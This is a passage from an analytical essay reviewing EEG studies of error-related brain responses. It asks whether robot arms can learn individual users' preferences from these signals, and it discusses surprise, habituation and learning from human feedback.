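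Out of 100 reaches, 70 missed and 30 succeeded. The researchers told participants that the goal was to grasp the glass and that the arm might fail, but not how often. Other experiments of this kind had shown mostly successes. If participants had learned the frequencies, a grasp would have been more surprising (1.20) than a miss (0.36), so a response that tracks surprise should have been larger after grasps.

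The researchers analysed 23 people and found the typical error responses after the misses, even though misses were more than twice as common as grasps. Alpha activity, a brain rhythm of about 8 to 12 cycles per second, dropped more after the grasps. Such drops often follow new or unusual events, and the researchers interpret this one as a sign that the viewers' brains treated the grasps as rare. However, every grasp was also a success, so the drop could reflect either rarity or success. Telling which would require a comparison with an experiment in which successes are common.

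Albrecht objects that an outcome can be frequent in an experiment without being expected. People have watched hands pick up glasses all their lives, and 100 trials in about 20 minutes may not change what they expect of a hand. If they still expected success on each trial, every miss surprised them, and the result is not evidence against the surprise explanation. Sailing knots were new to the volunteers in the other experiment, so a few showings could shape their expectations.

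This objection is reasonable, but it makes the surprise theory harder to test. If a response to a rare event counts as surprise, and so does a response to a common event because the viewer must have expected something else, then no result could count against the theory. Researchers can avoid this problem by asking people what they expect, as Albrecht and Bellebaum did. Pezzetta and colleagues asked their participants how much the arm felt like their own, but not what it would do next.

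Their proposal that the brain detects "deviation from the prediction of how learned actions should correctly deploy" also mixes the two meanings of "expect". A viewer who has just seen 20 misses in 30 reaches may well predict another miss while still thinking that the hand is supposed to take the glass.

The experiment also does not rule out signed prediction error. If a miss is worth −1 to the viewer and a grasp +1, then with 70% misses a miss has a signed error of −0.6 and a grasp +1.4. The miss is still worse than expected, but its error would be −1.4 if only 30% of reaches missed. To test this, researchers would need to compare the size of the response to misses between groups that see them often and rarely.

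Other studies have varied the frequency of mistakes, and their results conflict. Albrecht describes an experiment by Wang and colleagues in which the brain responded differently to right and wrong actions when half of the observed actions were wrong, even though both were equally common. The difference disappeared when 80% were wrong. Núñez Castellar and colleagues studied people's own mistakes and found a difference between the brain's responses to wrong and right actions when 75% of the actions were right, but none when only 35% were. Pezzetta, in a doctoral thesis that includes the grasping experiment, notes that several studies with equal numbers of right and wrong actions found no response to observed errors, and others had mixed results. So frequency matters in some tasks, and the virtual hand may be a special case because grasping is so familiar.

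In *Wronger than wrong* (2017), Spinelli and colleagues also showed people a virtual arm reaching for a glass, but some misses were small and others large. The early negative wave and the slower rhythm of 4 to 8 cycles per second both grew with the size of the miss, but the later positive wave, which researchers link to awareness of the error, did not.

A graded response would be useful for the robot arm if it carried over, because passing one centimetre from a wine glass is worse than passing five centimetres away. But a large miss also departs further from the path a viewer would predict, so the graded response could still be a measure of surprise. It also doesn't appear in every task. In Albrecht's research, pianists responded more strongly to more severe mistakes in their own playing. When they observed someone else's mistakes, their response distinguished right notes from wrong ones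 but not slight mistakes from serious ones.

### A machine that plays the wrong note half the time

Among the experiments that hold frequency constant, *Sharing errors with human and non-human agents* (Musco, Sacheli and colleagues, 2025) comes closest to involving a robot. The researchers scanned 26 people with fMRI and analysed data from 24. Participants took turns with a partner to play one of two musical notes. The partner appeared on screen as either a human hand or a robotic piston pressing a button. The same software controlled both, but participants were told that another person controlled the hand.

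Coloured cues showed which note the partner was supposed to play, and it played the wrong one in half of the trials. In some blocks, the participant and partner played a two-note melody together, and the participant lost a point when the partner played a wrong note. In others, each played a separate note, and the participant lost no points for the partner's errors.

Wrong notes raised activity in medial frontal cortex and several other regions, including the anterior insula on both sides. This effect did not differ significantly between the hand and the piston, or between errors that lost people a point and errors that didn't. People reacted more slowly after a wrong note, especially when it lost them a point. This slowing was about as large for the piston as for the hand. A classifier using the detailed pattern of activity distinguished the piston's errors from the hand's 71% of the time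 when the two partners shared a goal, but did no better than chance when they didn't. So the brain responses to the hand's and the piston's errors are similar in size but may differ in kind.

Musco and colleagues conclude that the cues made people expect a particular note and that wrong notes violated the expectation. But there were only two notes, and the partner played the wrong one half the time, so the cue indicated the correct note without helping people predict which one they would hear. Unless people kept predicting the right note through nearly 200 wrong ones, they were responding to a mismatch between the note played and the note required. That response need not involve disliking the outcome, because it also appeared when the error carried no penalty.

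In Rawls and colleagues' study, by contrast, students' feedback-related negativity distinguished success from failure only when points were at stake. The two studies used fMRI and EEG, which measure different things. Musco and colleagues also note that the medial frontal activity they found did not extend into the anterior cingulate cortex, which researchers usually regard as the source of the negative wave. And a finding of "no significant difference" in a sample of 24 leaves room for a modest effect of the stakes.

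*Learning From the Slips of Others* (2018), a study of people's trust in automated agents, found a larger late positive wave after errors by a reliable algorithm than after errors by an unreliable one. The researchers attribute this to the reliable algorithm's errors being rarer and therefore more unexpected. The earlier negative wave did not differ significantly, and they suspect it was too small to measure well in people who were only observing.

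### When people learn how well they did

Studies of feedback, in which people learn how their own action turned out, conflict in a similar way. Albrecht describes an experiment by Ferdinand and colleagues in which people estimated a time interval and received good news in 20% of trials, bad news in 20% and middling news in 60%. The feedback-related negativity depended on how rare the news was, not on whether it was good, although a later positive wave was larger after good news. Oliveira and colleagues asked people whether they thought they had succeeded before telling them the result. The feedback-related negativity was larger when the result contradicted their answer, even when people who thought they had failed learned that they had succeeded. Chase and colleagues found the largest feedback-related negativity after rare bad news and no difference between common good news and common bad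 news, which fits signed prediction error better. Timing may be one reason for the conflict. Talmi and colleagues' gamblers produced separate signals for winning and for probability before a combined one, so the answer may depend on which wave researchers measure and when.

### What a robot's decoder would pick up

Surprise contributes to the response. People's medial frontal activity rises when a knot unexpectedly comes out right, and viewers of the 2013 shell game produced the larger wave after an unexpected correct choice, so the response isn't limited to mistakes. But surprise at rare events can't explain the response to a hand that misses most of the time, or to a partner that plays the wrong note half the time. In these cases, people seem to respond to the action's failure to meet a standard.

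The two findings are compatible if the brain compares an action both with what usually happens and with what is supposed to happen. Which comparison matters more could depend on the task. Everyone knows what a hand reaching for a glass is supposed to do, and seeing it miss a few dozen times doesn't change that. Viewers of the shell game have no such standard for the tricked player, but they know exactly what to predict. This guess fits the experiments, but nobody has tested it by varying both what viewers expect and what is supposed to happen within one task, while asking viewers about both.

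A user watching a robot arm would probably be somewhere in between. People have little experience of robot arms, so they would predict this arm's movements mostly from what it has done recently. But they have plenty of experience with cups and glasses, and a near miss might violate a standard they have held since childhood. If so, only part of the response to a near miss might depend on the arm's recent behavior.

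The methods used in these studies limit how far the results apply to an actual decoder. fMRI shows that medial frontal cortex responds to surprise, but not whether it does so within the half second that the decoder examines. Schiffer and colleagues also found the response about two centimetres from where an earlier combined EEG and fMRI study had located the source of the negative wave, and they call the comparison inconclusive. The virtual arm study recorded brain activity fast enough, but participants saw the arm as attached to their own body, so its misses may have felt partly like their own. A robot's user only watches, which tends to weaken the signal. In the shell game, viewers can follow a player's beliefs, and it isn't clear what the equivalent would be for an arm that follows a policy. The piston is at least a machine, but participants saw it as a series of still pictures and had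 to wait for its note before playing their own.

These experiments also averaged trials before comparing them. Pezzetta and colleagues had only 30 grasps per person, and Albrecht and Bellebaum had about 50 trials for each combination of conditions. A robot has to use one recording at a time, and small effects such as the early wave in the shell game may disappear in the noise. If mistakes were rare in the decoder's training data, it could also learn to rely on signals of rarity, such as the drop in alpha, which may have little to do with error.

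Researchers could check this by training a decoder on a typical dataset, with mistakes in 20% to 35% of trials, and then applying it to a block in which the same robot usually makes the mistake and occasionally gets it right. If the decoder classifies the rare correct movements as errors, it has learned to detect surprise. If it classifies the common wrong movements as errors, it has learned something closer to a standard of correctness. It might do both, in which case the robot would receive a low reward for correct and wrong movements alike.

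Even a decoder that passed this test would have shown only that it can detect mistakes everyone recognises. A bowline has one correct form, the ball is under one shell, and a hand either takes the glass or misses it. The experimenters chose such tasks so that viewers would agree on what was wrong. But users can have different preferences about how close to a wine glass is too close.

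## Can the response show what a particular person prefers?

One user may object when the arm passes within six centimetres of the glass, and another only when it passes within three. If they watch the same trips, they will agree about most of them, since a trip at one centimetre bothers both and a trip at ten bothers neither. They disagree only about trips between three and six centimetres, so those trips provide a test. If the first user's brain produces an error response at four centimetres and the second user's doesn't, the response must depend on something that differs between them.

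Both users saw the same trips, equally often. If surprise depended only on frequency, it would be the same for both, while signed prediction error, mismatch and evaluation could differ. But expectations also have other sources. A user who misjudges distances, or who once saw the arm hit the glass, may expect trouble at four centimetres where another user expects none. The test can therefore rule out surprise that all viewers share, but not surprise particular to one viewer.

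### An arm that learns how close is too close

Researchers at EPFL, a technical university in Lausanne, ran almost exactly this experiment with a real robot arm and a wine glass. In their first report, *Inferring subjective preferences on robot trajectories using EEG signals* (2019), they pointed out that earlier work had judged a machine's actions by the same objective criteria for everyone. They found that people also produce an ErrP when they judge a robot's path by their own criteria.

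Batzianoulis, Iwane and colleagues (2021) give the fuller account in *Customizing skills for assistive robotic manipulators*. Each of their 13 participants faced a robotic arm that moved from one side of a table to the other, with an obstacle in the middle. The participant pushed a joystick to start each trip, and the arm then steered itself around the obstacle. Two settings, changed at random between trips, determined how much room the arm left and how strongly it swerved. The researchers asked people to let go of the joystick when they found the motion undesirable, meaning that it risked a collision. When they let go, the arm moved farther from the obstacle. People let go in about 110 of some 400 trips, on average one second after the arm set off.

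At that moment, people were reacting to where the arm seemed to be heading, before anything had gone wrong. The researchers call this "error expectation".

The researchers then trained a separate decoder for each person, labeling the trips that person had interrupted "error" and the rest "no error". When the decoder was given the right half second of EEG, it classified 84% of trips correctly. When it had to scan the whole trip, as it would in use, its accuracy fell to 71%. That figure is hard to judge because people accepted about 73% of the trips, so a decoder that never reported an error would have done just as well, unless the researchers gave both kinds of trip equal weight in the score.

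The arm learned from the decoder by inverse reinforcement learning, which starts with examples of good behaviour and looks for a reward that would explain them. The examples usually come from an expert. Here they were a few random trips by the arm itself, and the decoder determined how much each one counted. If *p* is the decoded probability of an error on a trip, the weight of the trip is *w* = 1 − *p*. The algorithm looks for the reward function that makes

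Σ *w*<sub>*i*</sub> *L*<sub>*i*</sub>

as large as possible, where *L*<sub>*i*</sub> measures how well a candidate reward function explains trip *i*. The candidates consisted of bell-shaped curves centred on the obstacle, so the algorithm was in effect working out how wide a ring around the glass the person would accept.

In Kim and colleagues' later system, 1 − *p* was the reward. Here it is only a weight, so a trip that probably produced an error response has little influence on what the arm learns. The method can therefore tolerate some inconsistency in the decoder. In one case the decoder gave two accepted trips weights of 0.91 and 0.81 and a very similar third trip only 0.35, but the arm still settled on a path between the first two.

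The arm needed only three to five random trips before it began to use what it had learned. Eight people continued with the wine glass. They interrupted 60 of 224 trips (27%) before the arm learned and 9 of 336 (3%) afterwards. The other five used the arm to pick up and place objects on a cluttered table, and their interruptions fell from 41 of 192 trips (21%) to 24 of 320 (7.5%).

This large drop doesn't show that the arm learned anything personal. The random trips included some that nearly everybody would reject, so an arm that kept well away from the glass for everyone would also have caused fewer interruptions. The better evidence is that the arm learned different paths for different people. Across four separate rounds of learning, it consistently passed closer to the glass for one participant than for another. But the learned settings overlapped between people, and the researchers did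 not have anyone judge an arm trained on another person's brain responses. If people had interrupted that arm more often than their own, the evidence for personal learning would be much stronger.

### How much of the response is personal

The same group later analysed recordings from 17 people who had done the wine-glass task to see how closely the brain response followed each person's own standard. Participants watched about 400 trips each and interrupted 27% of them on average. The decoders had an average AUC of 0.86. The AUC is the probability that a decoder gives a higher error score to a randomly chosen rejected trip than to a randomly chosen accepted one, so random guessing would give 0.5 no matter how rare rejections are.

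For each trip, the researchers calculated how far the arm travelled and how close it came to the glass. For trips the participant interrupted, they used the path the arm would have taken. People consistently rejected short trips that nearly touched the glass and accepted long, wide ones. They disagreed about trips near the boundary, just as the two users with limits of six and three centimetres would.

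The researchers then made two maps for each person, one of the trips that the person interrupted and one of the trips that the decoder classified as errors. A person's two maps correlated at 0.65 on average, compared with 0.51 for maps from different people. In a second analysis, the researchers fitted a simple rule to each person's decoded brain responses and used it to predict the trips on which that person and others would let go of the joystick. The rule was right 89.9% of the time for the person it was fitted to and 88.1% of the time for other people (p = 0.02).

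The response does follow the individual's standard, but it mostly follows one that people share. Accepting every trip would have been right about 73% of the time. A rule based on someone else's brain responses adds about 15 points to that, and a rule based on the person's own adds fewer than two more, or about seven trips in 400. But there was not much room for a larger personal effect. The share of rejected trips varied between people with a standard deviation of seven points. If everyone had ranked the trips in the same order and differed only in how many they rejected, two people picked at random would have disagreed about roughly 8% of them. Accuracy on those disputed trips alone would be more informative than accuracy on all of them.

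Rules fitted to the joystick releases did better than rules fitted to the brain responses, which isn't surprising, since both had to predict joystick releases. A joystick is therefore probably the better option for anyone who can use one, but the researchers developed the brain-response method for people with severe paralysis, who may not be able to.

### What the joystick and the instructions contribute

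The match between a person's two maps could also have a less interesting explanation. The decoder learned from moments when the person let go of a joystick, and that movement itself affects the EEG. Several of the 16 electrodes sat over the parts of the brain that control movement. A decoder that detected only the hand opening would reproduce each person's joystick map, including the personal boundary. The arm also changed course right after each release, and its motors changed sound, neither of which happened on accepted trips.

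The researchers have some good replies. The early negative wave began about a tenth of a second before the release and peaked almost at the moment of release, too early to be a reaction to the arm's change of course. The main change in brain rhythms was a rise at 4 to 8 cycles per second, which is typical of error monitoring, whereas movement mostly affects faster rhythms.

They also ran a control experiment with seven new people and could use the data from six. In one condition, people used the joystick as before. In the other, the experimenter held the joystick and never let go, even when the arm hit the glass, and people rated each trip afterwards from 1 to 10, where 1 to 3 meant they would have let go. The average responses to rejected trips correlated at 0.87 between the two conditions, and the researchers found no significant difference at any point in time.

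The correlation is reassuring but slightly inflated, because the researchers shifted the waveforms in time to match as well as possible before comparing them. They did this because, without a joystick release, nobody knows exactly when a person objected. The finding of no significant difference means very little. With six people, the statistical test they used can't produce a p-value below about 0.03. After correction for the 256 time points in a half-second window, the two conditions would have had to differ in the same direction in all six people at more than 60% of those points to count as different. A stronger control would test whether a decoder trained with the joystick could predict people's ratings when they weren't using the joystick.

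Even a perfect control of this kind would remove only the hand movement. In both conditions the researchers asked people to look out for trips that came too close, and that instruction may matter more than the movement. When people watch for a rare kind of event and then see one, the EEG shows a large positive wave, the P300, about a third of a second later or more, even if they find the event neither good nor bad. Batzianoulis and colleagues mention a theory that the later, positive part of the ErrP is a delayed P300. The rejected trips were the rare kind, at 27% of the total, with a surprise of 1.31 against 0.31 for accepted ones. A cautious person and a daring person would judge different trips too close, so their responses would follow their personal boundaries even if neither of them cared what happened to the glass.

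An instructed goal is different from a preference. People can follow an instruction very carefully without caring about the result, but they would have their preferences even without the instruction. In the wine-glass task the two probably coincided, since few people enjoy seeing a glass break. The researchers set the goal of avoiding a collision, and the participants decided only how much risk was too much.

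Even that decision may not reflect values. Suppose a person lets go when

π(*d*) × *L* > *k*,

where π(*d*) is the chance of a collision they see in a trip with clearance *d*, *L* is how bad a collision would be for them, and *k* is how much they mind interrupting the arm. Let *k* be 0.05 for everyone. At four centimetres, one person sees a 10% chance of a collision and puts the loss at 1. Another sees a 2% chance and puts the loss at 5. The product is 0.1 for both, so both let go. If they learned that the true chance was 2%, only the second would still object. Nothing in the joystick data or the EEG distinguishes these two people, although a robot that wanted to serve them would need to. Eight of the 13 participants saw the arm hit the obstacle, about four times each, and the others never did, so it would be odd if they all had the same beliefs about the risk.

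### Judging by a borrowed standard

An experiment in Freiburg gave participants an explicit goal. In *Learning User Preferences for Trajectories from Brain Signals*, Kolkhorst, Burgard and Tangermann (2019) recorded brain signals from 11 people as they watched videos of a robot arm moving over a table. In each of 16 tasks, participants first saw a reference path, then watched nine pairs of videos and judged which path in each pair was closer to the reference. After each pair, they read an on-screen statement, sometimes false, that one path was better. At least two seconds later, they pressed a button if they agreed.

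The researchers tried to work out from the EEG which path of each pair the participant considered better. Guessing would be right about half the time.

| Signal | Correct |
|---|---|
| EEG during the start of each video | 53% |
| EEG during the middle of each video | 63% |
| EEG during the end of each video | 59% |
| EEG in the second after the sentence appeared | 76% |
| EEG from the videos and the sentence together | 78% |
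| Button press | 92% |

The sentence worked much better than the videos. A false claim produced an extra positive wave about 400 milliseconds after it appeared. But this wave shows that the participant disagreed with the sentence, and a sentence can be false without being unwelcome. A false claim about which of two numbers is larger might well produce the same wave. The researchers add that participants probably didn't read the whole sentence, because after many repetitions they only had to check which path number came first. The method amounts to asking a yes-or-no question and reading the answer from the EEG instead of a button press. That could be valuable for someone who can't press a button, and the question could be about a preference, but it has little to do with an involuntary reaction to a robot's behaviour.

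The response to the videos is closer to what a robot would need, and 63% is not bad for signals with no clear starting point. But the decoder had to distinguish paths that resembled the reference from paths that didn't, so it may have detected participants' recognition of the path they had just seen, or their reaction to the few videos in which the arm bumped into something or dropped an object.

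Kolkhorst and colleagues chose reference paths so that they could measure success in the same way for everyone, and they acknowledge that these paths didn't always match what participants preferred. When asked after each task, participants said that the reference matched their own preference in 78% of cases. The remaining tasks are the most relevant to this question because the instructed goal differed from the preference. If the decoder worked equally well on those tasks, it was detecting the instructed goal, but the researchers don't report that comparison.

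They report that rankings based on EEG were about as good as rankings based on button presses (0.82 against 0.81, where 1 is the best possible ranking). The EEG rankings gave more weight to comparisons where the decoder was confident, information that the button presses didn't provide. Without this weighting, the EEG rankings scored 0.75. They suggest that a weak brain response might mark pairs that the person found equally good, where a button forces an arbitrary choice. If this held for people's own preferences, the EEG would contain information that a yes-or-no button leaves out.

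### Statements that clash with people's own values

The clearest evidence about standards that people already hold comes from studies of reading. In *Right or Wrong?*, Van Berkum, Holleman and colleagues (2009) recruited 21 members of a strict Christian party in the Netherlands, which then admitted only men, and 22 non-religious men who voted for parties with opposite views. Participants read statements one word at a time, such as "I think euthanasia is an acceptable course of action" or the same sentence with "unacceptable", and then said how far they agreed.

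This study applies the test with two people directly, because the word one group found objectionable was welcome to the other. The two groups showed the same pattern of responses to opposite statements. A positive wave came 200 to 250 milliseconds after the word that revealed the clash with a person's views, followed by a small negative wave at about 400 milliseconds and another positive wave between 500 and 650. When the same words came before the topic, as in "I think it is acceptable that people consider euthanasia", the difference disappeared. So the response depended on the whole opinion, not the word alone.

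Nobody had assigned these values to the participants, which is a clear advantage over the reference paths. But participants with different values may also have had different expectations. Someone who firmly opposes euthanasia and reads "I think euthanasia is an" may expect the next word to be "unacceptable". Van Berkum and colleagues list this among three possible causes of the negative wave, which also grows when a word makes no sense in its sentence. They note that participants knew they would often see statements they disagreed with, but readers may still anticipate the word they agree with.

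The task also required participants to evaluate every statement, so the experiment can't show whether the response would occur in someone who was only reading. The researchers analysed only strong opinions that fitted the participant's group, leaving out the 13% of answers that went against it. Those answers could help show whether the response follows a person's own view or his community's, for example when a strict Christian disagrees with his party on divorce. When the researchers added moderate opinions, all three waves became smaller. This fits a response that depends on how much a person objects, but it also fits one that depends on expectation, since people with mild opinions probably have weaker expectations about the next word.

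A recent experiment removes some of these doubts. Meng, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *Comparing Brain Responses to Moral and Semantic Violations*, analysed data from 33 people who read short texts for comprehension and did not have to judge them. The same sentence followed one of three openings. For example, a driver sped up when children were crossing the road (morally wrong), when her car had no petrol (nonsensical), or in ordinary circumstances.

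The researchers also used a language model from OpenAI to estimate how surprising the critical word was. Its surprise averaged 6.3 bits in the ordinary version, 8.1 in the immoral one and 12.0 in the nonsensical one. If the response depended only on surprise, the nonsensical version should have had the greatest effect. But the immoral version produced a long-lasting positive wave from about 300 milliseconds, while the response to the nonsensical version began later and seemed to lie farther forward on the head. The size of the wave depended on how morally acceptable the text was, even after the analysis accounted for plausibility, but it did not depend on plausibility once the analysis accounted for moral acceptability.

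This is decent evidence that the brain registers "wrong" separately from "unlikely" even when the reader isn't asked to judge. But almost everyone condemns the wrongs used in the experiment, so it is better evidence about shared norms than about the reader's own preferences. Earlier studies that compared the two kinds of violation also conflict, as Meng and colleagues acknowledge. Some found this late wave only for moral violations, and others found it for neither. Reading about a reckless driver is also very different from watching a robot arm, so a decoder that detects ErrPs may not pick up these responses.

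### Checking the response against choices

Economists usually infer what a person prefers from their choices. In the studies with robots, the brain response had to match a joystick release or a reference path, and neither is a choice between outcomes that the person will have to live with. In *Neural Activity Reveals Preferences Without Choices* (2014), Smith, Bernheim, Camerer and Rangel used choices as the standard. They recorded people's brain responses to options while the people were not making a decision. They then built models relating those responses to choices and used them to predict choices between new items and by new groups of people. They consider the predictions accurate enough to be useful where data on choices are missing.

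This is the closest any of these studies comes to measuring preference, and it shows that brain activity can contain information about what people would choose even when nobody has asked them to choose. But the researchers still needed real choices to learn which brain responses went with them. A model could also predict a new group's choices by learning what most people like, without any information about how the group's members differ, much as a rule from somebody else's brain was right about 88% of the trips in the wine-glass task. And the participants were responding to options put in front of them, while an ErrP follows something that a person or a machine has just done, so a decoder for one may be useless for the other.

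The same standard would work for a robot arm. People could first choose between close and wide routes when the wide one has a drawback, such as a longer wait for their drink. These choices would show how much each person values clearance. The researchers would then ask half of the participants to watch for trips that pass too close and the other half to watch for trips that waste time. Before some trips, they would also ask everyone which route they expected. If a person's error responses changed with the instruction, the decoder would be detecting whatever people had been asked to look for. If the responses matched the person's earlier choices regardless of instruction or expectation, the robot could usefully learn from them.

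The wine-glass studies did neither. They show that an ErrP can reflect a personal boundary in people who have been assigned to look for trips that cross it. A user at home has no such assignment and will see the same arm make the same trip far more than 400 times.

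## What happens to the response as behaviour becomes familiar?

A user who has watched the arm squeeze past the glass for a few weeks will probably produce a weaker error response than on the first day. Psychologists use the term habituation for this weakening of a response to a repeated event. A robot that learns from the response has to account for why it weakened, because the user may still mind the movement.

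The user may have learned to expect the close route, so it no longer comes as a bad surprise. The brain may also respond less to any sight, good or bad, after many repetitions (sensory habituation). The user may be tired or bored and have stopped paying attention. Or they may no longer care whether the arm keeps its distance.

On any one trip, the EEG may look the same in all four cases, but they differ in what would bring the response back.

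| Cause | What has changed | What should restore the response |
|---|---|---|
| Updated expectations | The user predicts the close route | A run of wide trips, then a close one |
| Sensory habituation | The familiar sight has less effect | A close trip that looks different, for instance with a new cup |
| Fatigue or boredom | The user pays less attention to everything | A rest, or a more interesting task |
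| Changed preference | The user no longer minds the close route | Nothing, unless the user's preference changes again |

### How expectations catch up

A simple learning rule describes how expectations change. Let *v*(*t*) be the value the user places on trip *t*, and *E*(*t*) the value they expected just before it. The signed prediction error is *v*(*t*) − *E*(*t*), and the user's expectation for the next trip is

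*E*(*t* + 1) = *E*(*t*) + *a*(*v*(*t*) − *E*(*t*)),

where *a* is a number between 0 and 1 that sets how much the user learns from one trip. Suppose *a* is 0.2, the user starts out expecting the wide route (+1), and the arm always takes the close one (−1). Each trip then closes a fifth of the remaining gap between what the user expects and what they get.

| Trip | Expected value | Signed error | Evaluation |
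|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1.00 | −2.00 | −1 |
| 2 | 0.60 | −1.60 | −1 |
| 3 | 0.28 | −1.28 | −1 |
| 5 | −0.18 | −0.82 | −1 |
| 10 | −0.73 | −0.27 | −1 |
| 20 | −0.97 | −0.03 | −1 |

By the tenth trip, the error is about an eighth of its original size, although the user dislikes the route just as much as before.

The errors also have a fixed total. According to the rule, each error equals the change in expectation divided by *a*. When we add up the errors over *n* trips, all the expectations in between cancel, which leaves

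Σ (*v*(*t*) − *E*(*t*)) = (*E*(*n* + 1) − *E*(1)) / *a*.

The expectation can only move between −1 and +1, so with *a* = 0.2 the total error stays between −10 and +10. If the arm always goes close, the average error is −0.89 over 10 trips, −0.10 over 100 and −0.01 over 1,000. If it always goes wide, the average also ends up at zero. A machine that judged its behaviour by the long-run average of this signal would rate the two behaviours equally.

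The sequence of errors doesn't show whether the route is bad, either. A user who expected +3 and got +1 would produce the same errors as one who expected +1 and got −1, because the errors depend only on the difference between expectation and outcome. The first user likes the route but expected a better one.

How quickly the error shrinks depends on *a*. When *a* is 0.2, the error halves about every three trips, and when it is 0.02, about every 34. The model covers only the part of the response that depends on expectations. A response to a broken standard need not fade this way. For example, the virtual hand that usually missed its glass still produced error responses.

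### What a one-sided detector misses

A decoder that detects perceived errors but not pleasant surprises loses half of the information in a signed prediction error.

Suppose the detector reports an error whenever the signed error is below −0.5. With the numbers above, it reports an error on each of the first seven close trips and none after that. Once the user fully expects the close route, another close trip gives a signed error of 0, while a first wide trip gives +2, the largest value possible here. The detector reports no error in either case, so an arm that uses 1 − *p* as its reward gets about the same high reward for the route the user dislikes and the route they have wanted all along.

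A detector that also recognised pleasant surprises would not have this problem, because the wide trip would stand out clearly.

The one-sided detector recovers if the arm keeps going wide. After five wide trips, the user in the example expects 0.34, so a return to the close route would give an error of −1.34, which the detector would pick up. It can therefore detect a change for the worse, but not behaviour that has been bad for a long time.

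### Boredom in a maze

There is some direct evidence that the response weakens during work with a robot. In *Characteristics of error-related potentials during large-scale maze exploration by humans and robots* (Fuji and Natsume, 2024), people searched a large maze with an autonomous robot. At each junction the person chose a direction, and 30% of the time the robot went a different way. These mismatches produced an ErrP at the usual time and a rise in the brain rhythm at 4 to 8 cycles per second. In the second half of the task, both weakened, and a neural network trained to recognise the ErrP was right less often. Some participants said they were bored, and the researchers suggest that boredom changed the response.

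In their review, Achanccaray and colleagues say more firmly that boredom makes the ErrP smaller. But comparing the two halves can't separate boredom from the other explanations. People probably began by expecting the robot to obey. If obedience is worth +1 and disobedience −1, then a robot that disobeys 30% of the time has an expected value of 0.4, and the signed error for a wrong turn falls from −2 to −1.4 as people find this out. If they learned the disobedience rate slowly, the response would be weaker in the second half even if nobody were bored. The case for boredom would be stronger if the response shrank mainly in people who said they were bored, or if it recovered after a break.

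Having too much to do seems to have a similar effect to having too little. The same review describes an experiment in which people steered a robot arm while doing mental arithmetic. Their ErrPs to the arm's sudden stops were smaller when the arithmetic was harder. A user who is cooking dinner while the arm fetches a drink may dislike a near miss and still produce hardly any response, so it would be hard for an arm that learns in someone's home to distinguish a busy user from a contented one.

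### Responses that last for months

However, several studies report that the response is stable. In Ferrez and Millán's (2008) *Error-Related EEG Potentials Generated During Simulated Brain–Computer Interaction*, five people pressed keys to move a cursor to a target, and the system moved it the wrong way 20% of the time. Each person was recorded on two days about three months apart. A decoder trained on the first day's data recognised about 79% of errors and 83.5% of correct moves on the second day, roughly as well as one trained on the second day's data.

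Chavarriaga and Millán (2010), in *Learning from EEG Error-related Potentials in Noninvasive Brain-Computer Interfaces*, found that responses stayed stable over 50 to more than 600 days in people who only watched a cursor. Iwane, Chavarriaga and colleagues (2016), in *Spatial filters yield stable features for error-related potentials across conditions*, used these six people's recordings to test how well a decoder trained on one day works on another. With the standard method, the average AUC was 0.85 to 0.88 when training and testing were on the same day, and 0.81 to 0.83 when they were on different days. One person's decoder worked about as well after 628 days, while another's lost much of its accuracy.

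This is useful for anyone who wants to avoid recalibrating a decoder every week, but it has little bearing on habituation. Each person took part in two sessions up to 21 months apart, and saw the cursor only during those sessions. Ferrez and Millán also designed their game to prevent habituation by giving the cursor a new target every few steps.

The errors in these experiments were also random. If a cursor unpredictably goes wrong on 20% of its moves, the expected value settles at 0.6, and every wrong move has a signed error of −1.6 for as long as the experiment lasts. The model of updated expectations therefore predicts a lasting response. The response should disappear only when the bad behaviour is predictable, such as when the arm takes the close route every time, and none of these studies tested predictable bad behaviour.

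When Ferrez and Millán raised the error rate from 20% to 50%, the difference between the responses to wrong and correct moves kept its shape but became slightly smaller. A response to surprise alone would have shown no difference at 50%, and a response to signed error alone would have shown the same difference at both rates. The result lies between these predictions and closer to signed error, although a response to a broken rule would also explain most of it. According to *Errare machinale est*, Chavarriaga and Millán saw a similar reduction with 40% errors. The review also lists learning and fatigue over several sessions as effects that researchers still need to account for.

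Experience with robots might also affect the response. Achanccaray and colleagues point out that the volunteers in one study of emergencies during an assembly task had never worked with robots, and that experienced operators may respond differently. Comparing the two groups would be useful because a robot would learn from the responses of people who use it every day.

### Feedback that people give on purpose

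People who train a machine deliberately, by pressing buttons or moving a slider, also give less feedback over time, perhaps because they get tired or see less need to comment on behaviour that has stopped changing. MacGlashan, Ho and colleagues (2017), in *Interactive Learning from Policy-Dependent Human Feedback*, looked for evidence of the second reason that fatigue could not explain.

The researchers asked online workers to train a virtual dog to walk to a yellow square as fast as possible without stepping on green ones. After each step, the worker moved a slider between −50 (a mild electric shock) and +50 (praise and treats). The researchers had programmed the dog's behaviour in advance. In the first two rounds, the dog behaved badly (walking straight through the green), alright (avoiding the green by a detour) or well (taking the shortest permitted route). In the third round, every dog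 took the detour, so the first step of that round was the same for every worker and only the dog's earlier behaviour differed.

| Behaviour in the first two rounds | Mean rating of the same step | Median |
|---|---|---|
| Bad | +9.8 | +24 |
| Alright | −18.3 | −23.5 |
| Good | −10.8 | −18 |

Workers tended to reward the detour when the dog had behaved badly before and to punish it otherwise. Fatigue can't explain this difference, since everyone had watched the same number of rounds.

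MacGlashan and colleagues propose that feedback resembles what reinforcement learning researchers call the advantage of an action,

*A*(*a*) = *Q*(*a*) − *V*.

Here *Q*(*a*) is the expected total reward if the machine takes action *a* now and then continues as usual, and *V* is the expected total reward if it continues as usual. For the robot arm, *Q* is the value of the route. If the arm goes wide with probability *w*, then *V* = 2*w* − 1, so a close trip has an advantage of −2*w* and a wide trip an advantage of 2(1 − *w*). These advantages are the signed prediction errors of a user whose expectations match how often the arm takes each route. As the arm settles into one route, that route's advantage goes to zero, whether the route is good or bad.

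However, the ratings fit this idea only in part. A dog that repeats an alright performance has an advantage of about zero, and a dog that gets worse has a negative advantage. Workers punished both, with no significant difference between the two groups. They seem to have judged the dog partly against the goal they had been given, which would explain why they objected to mediocre behaviour even when it was familiar. The experiment lasted only three rounds, so it can't show whether they would have kept objecting.

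### Why one algorithm copes with fading feedback

MacGlashan and colleagues built COACH (Convergent Actor-Critic by Humans), an algorithm for this kind of feedback. After each action, COACH makes that action more likely if the feedback was positive and less likely if it was negative. It also divides the change by the action's probability, so that rare actions count as much as common ones. If there is no feedback, the policy doesn't change.

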